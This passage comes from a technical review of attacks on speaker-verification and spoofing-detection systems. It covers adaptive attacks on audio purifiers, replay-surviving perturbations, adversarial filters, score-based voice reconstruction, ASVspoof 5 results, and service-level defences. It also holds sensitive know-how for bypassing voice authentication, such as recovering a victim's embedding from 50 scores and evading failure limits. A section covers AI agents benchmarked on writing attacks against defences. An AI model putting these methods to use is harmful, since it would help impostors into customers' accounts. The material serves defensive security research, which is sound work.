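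| Adversarial training alone | 95.67 | 53.83 | 85.63 | 0.03 |
| With rounding | 95.74 | 64.08 | 79.84 | 0.31 |
| With added noise | 95.57 | 59.22 | 94.69 | 39.80 |
| With smoothing by averaging | 93.59 | 43.12 | 83.55 | 0.03 |
| With a median filter | 92.76 | 44.13 | 76.38 | 0.17 |
| With downsampling | 95.32 | 44.06 | 79.91 | 0.69 |
| With FeCo | 97.81 | 85.50 | 98.08 | 39.94 |

Combining two defences can work less well than using one. The two smoothing filters and downsampling lowered accuracy under PGD by about ten points when added to adversarial training, whereas FeCo raised it by 31.67 points.

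More than half of that gain disappeared when Chen and colleagues improved the attack. They varied the number of draws, the number of steps and the step size on a sample of 1,000 recordings. With 275 draws, 100 steps and a step size of one-twentieth of the budget, accuracy with FeCo fell to 60.62%. They report FeCo's benefit as the 13.62-point gain over the 47.0% for adversarial training alone.

Chen and colleagues attribute the benefit to FeCo's effect on training. FeCo produces a slightly different version of each recording every time, so the network learns from more varied examples, both genuine and adversarial. The higher accuracy on genuine audio supports this explanation, since a defence that only obstructed the attacker's gradients would not make the network better at recognising ordinary speech. Added noise also varies the training data, but they argue that it offers less variety.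 An attacker needed only about 50 draws to average out the noise, compared with about 275 for FeCo.

Some of the 13.62 points may still come from poor gradients, because Chen and colleagues report a levelling off after 275 draws but tried at most 300. They also count the extra work for the attacker as a benefit, since the attack needs 275 × 100 = 27,500 evaluations of the model with FeCo and 100 without it. But a white-box attacker runs these evaluations on their own computer, where no service can limit the number.

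EOT, a simple attack not tailored to FeCo, also succeeded more often than one designed for FeCo and was harder to hear. The designed attack computes adversarial features for the undefended model and repeats each frame about five times, so that FeCo's clustering should merge the copies and restore the intended sequence. Clustering recovered nearly the right frames, but in the wrong order.

### One modelled reformer against nine

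Wu and colleagues ran a milder adaptive test of their chain of nine reformers on the r-vector system. They compared an attacker unaware of the defence with two who knew about it. One knew that the system used a reformer but not how the reformer was trained, so this attacker used a similar network trained without added noise. The other had the exact parameters.

With equal numbers of genuine and adversarial trials, joint false acceptance was 17.75% for the unaware attacker, 20.35% for the partly informed one and 23.14% for the one with the parameters. Joint false rejection rose from 18.72% to 23.70%. These increases understate the effect of the attacker's knowledge, because half the trials in each rate are genuine and do not change with the attack. Without the genuine trials, which had an error rate of 14.59%, false acceptance works out at about 21%, 26% and 32%. Knowledge of the reformer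 therefore made the attack about 50% more successful.

Even 32% probably understates the danger, because both informed attackers computed their perturbations through one reformer while the defence used nine, and a perturbation that survives one pass may not survive eight more. An attacker could model all nine, since each is a small differentiable network and the whole chain has 27 transformer layers. The attack also used only five steps of BIM.

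Wu and colleagues note that the reformers beat the classical filters in all three cases. However, no attacker in this comparison knew about the filters. Joint false acceptance with the mean filter stayed between 28.72% and 28.81% throughout because the informed attackers had prepared for a reformer instead. Computing a gradient through a mean filter would have been easier than computing one through a reformer.

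### Noise and diffusion purifiers in 2026

Bai and colleagues ran 50-step MI-FGSM through each complete purifier and the ECAPA-TDNN model, with full knowledge of both. They then removed the purifier and scored the same adversarial recordings with the verification model alone. The EERs, in per cent, with the unaware attack for comparison, were:

| Purifier | Unaware attack | Adaptive attack | Adaptive recordings, purifier removed |
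|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.35 | – | – |
| Noise, 0.01 | 3.80 | 41.60 | 2.40 |
| AudioPure | 3.85 | 10.40 | 8.60 |
| PnP-Gaussian | 6.70 | 53.30 | 1.20 |
| PnP-Diff | 4.45 | 11.15 | 14.60 |
| PnP-Diff, 2 steps | 4.10 | 9.35 | 2.70 |
| PnP-Diff and AudioPure's denoiser | 4.35 | 11.95 | 14.60 |
| PnP-Diff and its own denoiser | 5.45 | 20.60 | 5.10 |

Every purifier does worse once the attacker knows about it. Two-step PnP-Diff has the lowest adaptive EER, but its lead over AudioPure is small given a sampling error of about 0.7 percentage points. Both have EERs of around 10%, far below the 41.60% and 53.30% of the two methods that simply add noise to the recording.

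The gap between AudioPure and plain noise is hard to believe. The two defences performed almost identically when the attacker did not know about them, so AudioPure's denoiser seemed to achieve almost nothing. If AudioPure's output is much like speech with plain noise added, a perturbation that survives the noise should usually survive AudioPure too. An attacker could then ignore the denoiser, compute the attack against plain noise and reach an EER much closer to 41.60%.

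A denoiser that hardly changes the audio can still make the gradient misleading. For example, the function $f(x) = x + 0.01\sin(1000x)$ never differs from $x$ by more than 0.01, but its slope ranges from −9 to 11. An attacker who follows its exact gradient will often move in a badly wrong direction, while one who treats the function as the identity does well. A neural network that makes small, erratic corrections could have the same effect. If AudioPure's does, its 10.40% would reflect how well this attack was optimised rather than how robust the purifier is.

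The last column suggests another explanation, which is that the figure for plain noise is too high. The recordings that produce an EER of 41.60% with noise produce only 2.40% without it. A perturbation that works under many different noise patterns would normally also work without noise, since the noisy versions are centred on the noise-free recording, but a perturbation fitted to one pattern may not. If the test used the same noise pattern for the attack and the scoring, plain noise was not a random defence, and an attacker who cannot predict the pattern would produce an EER below 41.60%.

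Bai and colleagues do not mention averaging over random draws or say whether each step used fresh noise. If each step did, MI-FGSM did some averaging because it keeps a running sum of past gradients, but it used only one draw per step, compared with the 275 that FeCo required. The two explanations could be partly separated by taking the recordings made to attack the plain-noise defence and scoring them with AudioPure, using fresh noise each time. An EER near 40% would suggest that the attack got poor gradients through the denoiser, and an EER near 10% would suggest that it reused a noise pattern.

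Until someone runs such a test, the EERs of around 10% are best treated as a lower bound on the damage an attacker can do. An adaptive attack shows that perturbations at least this harmful exist within the budget, and a better attack can only raise the EER.

A score-change detector would probably catch the attack on plain noise, which seems to have left the original score almost untouched.

### How diffusion purifiers for images fell

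Image researchers have already debated whether poor gradients explain low error rates. *DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2024) attributes much of the apparent robustness of diffusion purifiers for images, even in adaptive tests, to faulty gradients and to scoring each adversarial image only once.

The gradients are hard to compute because an image purifier may run many reverse steps, and ordinary software stores every intermediate value from each one. Attackers save memory by keeping only the output of each step and recomputing the rest as needed. Kassis and colleagues found errors in all the existing programs that did this. In some, rounding made the backward calculation use slightly different time steps from the forward one. Others left out part of the gradient for purifiers that use the original image as a guide. Many tests also averaged over too few random draws, whereas Kassis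 and colleagues used up to 128 for small images.

The second fault is that testing a random defence once understates the risk from repeated attempts. Suppose an adversarial recording still fools the system after 30% of random purifications. A test that purifies it once will record a successful defence 70% of the time, but an attacker who submits it ten times has a 97% chance of getting in at least once, if the purifications are independent. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) also warned about single evaluations in *DiffHammer*. A service can limit the number of attempts by locking an account after a few failures, but the EERs in the speaker tests do not measure the chance of getting in within even three attempts.

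When Kassis and colleagues corrected both faults, the share of images that withstood every attempt at the attack fell below 17.19%. They also prove that an attacker who follows accurate gradients through the purifier in effect steers the diffusion model itself. Because the model is a neural network, an attacker can choose an input that makes it produce something other than natural data. This contradicts the usual argument for diffusion purifiers, which is that the model pulls any input back towards natural data.

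Researchers disagree about which attack is best. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) found that PGD with EOT beat AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, and recommended it for testing these purifiers. *DiffAttack* (2023) added an extra loss at intermediate diffusion steps and reported much better results than earlier adaptive attacks. Wang and colleagues argued that averaging gradients over all random draws can mislead the attacker, and concentrated on the vulnerable draws. Kassis and colleagues found that AutoAttack with corrected gradients did better than the earlier attacks, and that the additions in *DiffAttack* and *DiffHammer* made attacks weaker. A standard attack with good gradients also beat more ingenious ones in the case of FeCo.

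Voting over several purified copies partly protected against perturbations with a fixed norm. Kassis and colleagues then defeated this defence with smooth, low-frequency changes that affect neighbouring pixels together, which random noise does not easily break up. *TARO* (2026) confirms that their attack reduces two standard diffusion purifiers to 0.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10, while its own purifier kept 90.10%. In that test, however, the attack averaged over 20 draws, whereas Kassis and colleagues could use 128, and they had developed it against older purifiers. The new result may be real progress, but the older purifiers also looked strong until someone designed an attack specifically for them.

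These findings do not apply directly to AudioPure. It uses one reverse step instead of many, so memory is no obstacle to an attacker, and the rounding of time steps should matter less. But random noise and repeated attempts matter just as much for speech.

### AI systems that write attacks

Breaking a defence has so far taken a specialist's time, which has limited how many defences anyone tests properly. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*, count more than thirty peer-reviewed defences that later analysis showed to be ineffective. Breaking one more is so routine that researchers rarely consider it publishable, and attack papers usually report breaking eight or more.

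Carlini and colleagues tested whether AI agents, given the paper and code for a defence, could write a program that produces successful adversarial examples. The benchmark has 51 implementations from real research projects and 24 that Google researchers had rewritten as teaching exercises. All of them defend image classifiers. An agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, broke 75% of the exercises but only 13% of the real implementations. The agent that did best on the real implementations broke 21% of them.

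The gap suggests that much of the difficulty came from untidy research code. Giving an agent the paper describing a successful attack on a defence did not help much, so these models also had trouble implementing a known attack. AI models have become far better at programming since 2025, so the rates from that year are probably much too low for current models.

A program can also measure whether the error rate rose, so an agent can try many attacks without a person judging each one. Trial and error can find faults like those that protected the diffusion purifiers, such as mismatched time steps and too few draws.

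If agents can do this cheaply, unseen attacks will no longer come mostly from a handful of published algorithms. An attacker could have an agent write a new algorithm for each defence, with a loss that includes that defence's own detector or purifier. Testing a detector on a known algorithm left out of its training would then be a weaker guide to how it will handle the next attack, which may not belong to any known family. Keeping the defence's code and parameters secret would still make the agent's task harder than in the benchmark, which supplies the code.

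Defenders can run the same agents before they release a system, and they have the advantage of full access to it. They could begin with the purifiers that have an adaptive EER of about 10%. The code for these purifiers is public, as is AudioPure's trained model.

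## Attacks that are not small added noise

Most of the defences described so far don't depend on which algorithm the attacker uses, but they do assume that the attacker added a small, easily disrupted change to a real recording. A certificate covers only small changes. Added noise and neural codecs work because most perturbations stop matching the model's gradients once anything disturbs them, and score-change detectors rely on the same weakness. Purifiers also need an underlying clean recording to recover. Some attacks break one of these assumptions, and speech made from scratch can break all of them.

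### Perturbations that survive a loudspeaker

Playing an attacked recording through a loudspeaker and re-recording it on a phone distorts the audio in several ways at once, so a fragile perturbation should not survive. Wang and colleagues measured how many of the PGD attacks in AdvSV 2.0, their over-the-air dataset, still worked after replay. The loudspeakers cost about $50 to $300, and the phone was 30 centimetres away. The table gives the percentage of impostors that each model accepted, averaged over nine combinations of loudspeaker and phone. The attacker computed the perturbation either on the target model or on the other three models together.

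| Target model | Computed on target, digital | Computed on target, replayed | Computed on other three, digital | Computed on other three, replayed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RawNet | 100 | 33.5 | 88.9 | 79.5 |
| ECAPA-TDNN | 100 | 100 | 70.3 | 57.8 |
| ResNet | 100 | 100 | 66.7 | 60.3 |
| x-vector | 100 | 100 | 88.2 | 75.8 |

Replay did not reduce the white-box attacker's success against three of the four models. The exception was RawNet, which learns its own features from the raw waveform. Wang and colleagues think this makes it more sensitive to replay than models that start from standard acoustic features.

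The perturbations probably survived partly because they were large. They could change each sample by up to 0.01 on the −1 to 1 scale, about eleven times the $\ell_\infty$ limit in the 2026 purifier tests. The plain noise that worked well in those tests had a standard deviation of 0.01, which made it far louder than the perturbations it was tested against but only about as loud as these. An operator could add more noise, but that would cause more errors on genuine audio.

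To help the attack on RawNet survive replay, Wang and colleagues trained a network to predict how a recording will sound after it is replayed through a given loudspeaker and phone. The attack starts from the predicted replay of the impostor's recording. After each PGD step, it predicts the replay of the modified recording, and it stops only when RawNet accepts that prediction. The success rate after real replay rose from 33.5% to 66.9%. For attacks that were computed on the other three models and targeted ECAPA-TDNN, it rose from 57.8% to 75.8%.

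Some of this gain may come from the stopping rule rather than from knowledge of loudspeakers. The ordinary attack stops as soon as the model accepts the digital version, so even a small drop in score during replay can make it fail. In the algorithm as printed, the gradient doesn't pass through the replay network. An attacker might therefore get part of the benefit by pushing the score well past the threshold, without knowing what equipment the replay will use.

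The transfer results are more worrying for a defender. An attacker who has never used the target system gets in 58% to 80% of the time by playing one recording through a loudspeaker. In the earlier tests of transfer between ECAPA-TDNN and Fast-ResNet34, at most 23% of attacks succeeded. After replay, perturbations computed on other models fooled RawNet more often than those computed on RawNet itself. Noise and codecs destroy effects that depend on a model's fine detail, and a perturbation that has to work on three models at once presumably can't rely much on such effects.

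The attack was easier because all four models were trained on the same dataset, VoxCeleb2, and the attacker used the target's enrolled recording itself. A real attacker would usually have a different recording of the victim and might face a model trained on private data.

### Filters instead of noise

An attacker can also reshape a recording rather than add anything to it. In the linear case, each output sample is a weighted sum of neighbouring input samples,

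$$y[n] = \sum_i m[i]\; x[n-i],$$

and the attacker chooses the weights $m$. This is how an equaliser works. It can turn some frequencies down without adding any hiss to the pauses, so the trace that gave FAKEBOB away in quiet frames would be missing.

Filtering also moves a recording far outside any certified radius. For the earlier four-second recording, removing a frequency band that holds 1% of its energy changes it by 1.26, more than 30 times the largest radius that 100,000 noisy copies could certify.

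*Malafide* (Panariello, Ge et al., 2023) uses a filter of this kind to fool spoofing detectors. A spoofing detector is a separate classifier designed to distinguish live human speech from synthetic or converted speech, and many systems run one alongside the verification model. The attacker clones the victim's voice to pass verification, then filters the clone to get it past the detector. The attacker sets the filter's weights by gradient descent to raise the detector's genuineness score across many clones from one speech generator. The central weight is fixed at 1 so that the output still sounds like the victim, but nothing else limits the size of the change.

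One filter then works on any sentence of any length from that generator, and the attacker can apply it during a live call. The table shows detection EERs, in per cent, for three detectors. Each figure is for the filter length that raised the EER the most.

| Detector | No filter | Filter made for this detector | Filter made for another detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| AASIST | 0.71 | 13.87 | 2.35 |
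| RawNet2 | 3.29 | 21.95 | 23.93 |
| wav2vec 2.0 with a classifier | 1.01 | 12.30 | 3.63 |

The detector built on wav2vec 2.0 did much better once Panariello and colleagues combined it with a verification model. With a 257-weight filter made for that detector, the combined system's EER rose only from 1.46% to 1.57%, while in the same test with AASIST it rose from 1.23% to 11.21%. They suggest that fooling the wav2vec 2.0 detector takes so much distortion that the clone no longer sounds enough like the victim to pass verification. If so, combining the two models makes the attack harder because one recording has to fool both.

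Todisco, Panariello and colleagues (2024), in *Malacopula*, aimed a similar filter at the verifier. It adds up filtered copies of the signal raised to different powers:

$$y = \sum_{k=1}^{K} x^k * c_k ,$$

where $*$ stands for the filtering operation above and each $c_k$ is a set of weights. The powers matter because an ordinary filter can only strengthen or weaken frequencies that are already there. Squaring a pure tone at 200 hertz produces one at 400, so Malacopula can add harmonics that the cloned voice lacks. Training pulls the embedding of the filtered clone towards the victim's, with one filter per victim and speech generator.

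Todisco and colleagues trained the filters on one verification model, CAM++, picked the best version using a second, ECAPA-TDNN, and tested it on a third, ERes2Net. All three became more likely to accept the clones, CAM++ most of all. But the filters badly damaged the speech. The most common scores on an automatic estimate of quality fell from around 3 or 4 to between 1 and 2. AASIST also detected the filtered clones more easily than the unfiltered ones for 11 of the 13 speech generators. These were studio recordings. Todisco and colleagues warn that the distortion could be harder to spot in ordinary calls because it resembles their background and channel noise.

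### What happened when the attacks were new to the detectors

ASVspoof is a series of public challenges in spoofing detection, and its fifth edition came close to a fair test of unknown attacks. *ASVspoof 5* (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2024) reports that entrants received training and development data with 16 kinds of synthetic or converted speech, and that the final test used 16 others. Seven of the test attacks added the adversarial filters Malafide, Malacopula or both, and the entrants' training data contained no adversarial filters. The people who built the speech generators had also tuned them against stand-in detectors and verifiers.

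AASIST had an EER of 29.12%, up from below 1% on the 2019 data. The best entry that used only the supplied data reached 8.61%, and the best with outside data and pre-trained models reached 2.59%. The filters were only one cause of the higher error rates, since the recordings, speakers and generators had also changed. In the fuller results paper, also titled *ASVspoof 5*, Wang, Delgado and colleagues (2026) report that performance fell under both adversarial attacks and neural compression.

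The challenge also measured how much a detector improves a verifier, using a weighted error that combines false rejections, accepted impostors and accepted spoofs. An ECAPA-TDNN verifier scored 0.687 alone and 0.681 with AASIST, a detector that had performed very well on older attacks but barely helped on these. The best entries reached 0.281 with the supplied data and 0.076 with outside data.

The organisers computed a second error metric at a threshold fixed in advance. The winning detector in each category ranked recordings well, but its scores were all between 0 and 1, above that threshold, so it would have accepted essentially every spoof. Rescaling the scores fixes this problem, which the EER alone would not have revealed.

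Detection has since improved a great deal. *Unified Shared Encoder in Spoof-Aware Speaker Verification with Hybrid Wavelet Prompt Tuning* (2026) reports an EER of 3.60% on the same test, with 4.97% on one of the Malacopula attacks. *Neural Defend ARCAS 290M* (2026) reports 0.14%, and its detector caught at least 99.9% of recordings for 15 of the 16 attacks, including both filters. These results are weaker evidence about unknown attacks than the 2024 ones, because the code for both filters was public by then. The first detector did worst, at 7.74%, on plain speech from YourTTS, a public text-to-speech system that imitates a voice from a short sample.

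Neural codecs can make spoofing detectors much less reliable. In *Exposing and Mitigating Neural Codec Vulnerabilities in Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026), passing recordings through seven neural codecs raised one strong detector's EER from 1.01% to an average of 51.2%. An operator who cleans incoming audio with a neural codec should therefore send the original recording to the spoofing detector, because the detector may not work on the cleaned version.

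### Speech built from the system's own scores

The filters still start from a clone of the victim's voice. The attack by Hwang and colleagues needs only the scores that the system returns, not a recording of the victim.

Their fastest attack works as follows. The attacker has a verification model $F$ of their own and picks 50 ordinary recordings $o_1, \dots, o_{50}$ whose embeddings under $F$ are nearly at right angles to one another. They submit all 50 under the victim's name. If the target system judges voices roughly as $F$ does, each score is approximately

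$$s_i \approx \langle F(o_i),\, v\rangle,$$

where $v$ is the victim's embedding under $F$. The attacker knows every $F(o_i)$ and every $s_i$, so least squares gives an estimate of $v$. A speech generator then turns the estimate into audio.

Existing generators were poor at the last step, producing speech that matches a given speaker embedding. When Hwang and colleagues gave YourTTS an embedding, the embedding of the resulting speech had an average cosine similarity of only 0.40 to the input. They fine-tuned YourTTS on a single fixed text to bring the two embeddings together, and added a second loss term to preserve the similarities between different speakers. The average cosine similarity rose to 0.84.

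The attack succeeds with a surprisingly poor estimate. The recovered embedding had a cosine of only about 0.31 with the true one, which is what projecting a 512-dimensional vector onto 50 random directions would give ($\sqrt{50/512} \approx 0.31$). But verification thresholds are low too, and the published threshold for the easiest target appears to correspond to a score of about 0.34. The generator also helps because it has learned to produce plausible voices, so it tends to turn a noisy estimate into something closer to a real voice.

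At the EER threshold, between 62.23% and 91.65% of attacks succeeded on the five English-language targets. At a stricter threshold, the range was 17.03% to 59.83%. A second version of the attack adjusts the generator's input step by step using the returned scores. It succeeded against all 100 victims sampled for each target, with an average of about 300 queries at the EER threshold and 800 at the stricter one. The same kind of search directly on the waveform needed about 6,300 and 13,600 queries. A stricter threshold therefore blocks many of the one-shot attacks but only increases the number of queries the second version needs.

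Hwang and colleagues did not test any commercial services, because the large providers restrict such research and the smaller ones they approached did not give permission. They expect their results to apply to commercial systems because those systems use similar networks.

A purifier can remove noise from generated speech, but the remaining voice still resembles the victim's. For the same reason, processing should change the score little more than it changes a genuine customer's, so a detector based on score changes would have little to measure. The argument for why these defences work on PGD therefore does not apply to generated speech. However, nobody seems to have tested them against this attack, and generated voices may prove less stable than real ones.

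Spoofing detection is the obvious defence, since the speech is synthetic. Hwang and colleagues tested one detector built on a self-supervised network and trained on the 2019 ASVspoof data. It flagged 55.90% of ordinary YourTTS speech but only 12.55% of the speech generated by their attack, compared with 8.05% of genuine recordings. They had not designed the attack to evade the detector. They suspect that fine-tuning the last stage of the generator removed the artefacts that detectors learn to recognise. They call this a small probe rather than a proper evaluation. A detector from 2026 might do much better.

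An attacker can also train a speech synthesizer to fool a detector. Cui, Salvi and colleagues (2026), in *Detector-Guided Vocoder Training for Adversarial Text-to-Speech Synthesis*, fine-tuned a vocoder with an extra loss term that rewards speech a chosen detector accepts as real. The equal error rate (EER) of that detector, RawNet2, rose from 5.8% to 39.05%. The EER of AASIST, which was not used in the training, rose from 0.85% to 21.09%. There was no perturbation to remove, and by one automatic measure the speech moved closer to real recordings. However, Cui and colleagues had trained all their detectors on synthetic speech from this one system. Such detectors may have learned little beyond the original vocoder's artifacts, and one trained on many generators would be harder to fool.

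### Measures outside the verification model

An operator can protect the service around the model instead of trying to clean or certify the audio. Most of the several measures available work by withholding information from the attacker or limiting the number of attempts. Transfer attacks are harder to stop this way because they need very little information and very few attempts.

A spoofing detector targets synthetic voices, so it is the right tool against clones, filtered clones and generated speech, subject to the error rates above. But in a transfer attack, the attacker can speak in their own voice and add a perturbation computed offline. Because the speech is human, the detector can only catch the attack by detecting the perturbation, which may be unlike anything in its training data. Playing the recording through a loudspeaker leaves traces that a replay detector could pick up, but feeding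 it directly into a phone line or an app does not.

Withholding scores is easy and more effective. FAKEBOB and both of Hwang and colleagues' attacks need scores, so returning only "accepted" or "rejected" deprives them of their input. The scores have to stay on the server, because an attacker who controls the device running verification can read them from memory. Returning rounded scores probably isn't enough. Rounding to the nearest 0.1 introduces an average error of 0.025, and Hwang and colleagues' attack worked even though their own model's scores differed from the targets' by 0.07 to 0.08 on average. Attacks that use only decisions also exist, though the one in their comparison needs at least 10,000 queries.

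A limit on attempts per account deals with these query attacks, because every query has to name the same victim. An attacker can switch phones but can't spread the queries over many accounts. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's 2017 digital identity guidelines capped consecutive failures of a biometric check at five, or ten if the system also tests for spoofing. By the calculation above, five queries would recover an embedding with a cosine similarity of about 0.10 to the true one, which is close to useless.

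An attacker can evade a limit on consecutive failures, though, if the count resets whenever the real customer logs in. The attacker can then make four attempts between logins and collect all 50 scores over 13 such intervals. Counting failures over months would prevent this but lock more accounts, and any limit on failures lets a malicious caller lock a customer out on purpose.

A limit of five attempts does very little against transfer attacks. If each attempt had a 58% chance of success, the lowest rate after replay in the table, and the chances were independent, at least one of five different recordings would be accepted about 99% of the time.

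An operator can also look for suspicious sequences of attempts. FAKEBOB submits batches of 50 nearly identical recordings, which no customer would do. The fixed-query attack instead submits 50 voices that are almost as different from one another as possible, all under the same claimed identity. Comparing the embeddings of failed attempts with each other should expose both patterns. Hwang and colleagues did not test such a monitor, and an attacker might hide the second pattern by choosing more similar voices, though this would make the attack's estimate worse. The monitor would also miss a transfer attack that succeeds on the first attempt, since there would be no sequence to detect.

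A service can ask the caller to say a newly chosen random phrase and check the words with a speech recogniser. This blocks recordings prepared in advance, including the 50 fixed queries, if the service returns no speaker score when the words are wrong. It also disrupts FAKEBOB if the phrase changes with every attempt, because the attack has to compare many versions of one recording. It does little against Malafide and Malacopula, because their filters don't depend on the words. An attacker can generate the phrase in a cloned voice and filter it immediately.

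Random phrases only delay transfer attacks. The attacker says the phrase, computes a perturbation for that recording and submits the altered audio. Wang and colleagues' PGD attack takes at most 20 steps, which a fast computer could probably finish before the service times out. Stronger liveness checks look for signs of a live person beyond the audio. Hwang and colleagues regard these checks as a serious defence and did not try to bypass them.

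A second factor, such as a registered phone or a security key, is the only measure here that works the same whether the attacker used a transfer attack, a filter, generated speech or any other method to produce the audio. The same 2017 guidelines allowed biometrics only in combination with a physical authenticator. With one in place, an attacker who fools the voice check still needs the device, so the voice check mainly protects a customer whose device someone has stolen. The arrangement fails if the service lets customers replace a lost device by voice alone, because the attacker can then call to report one lost.
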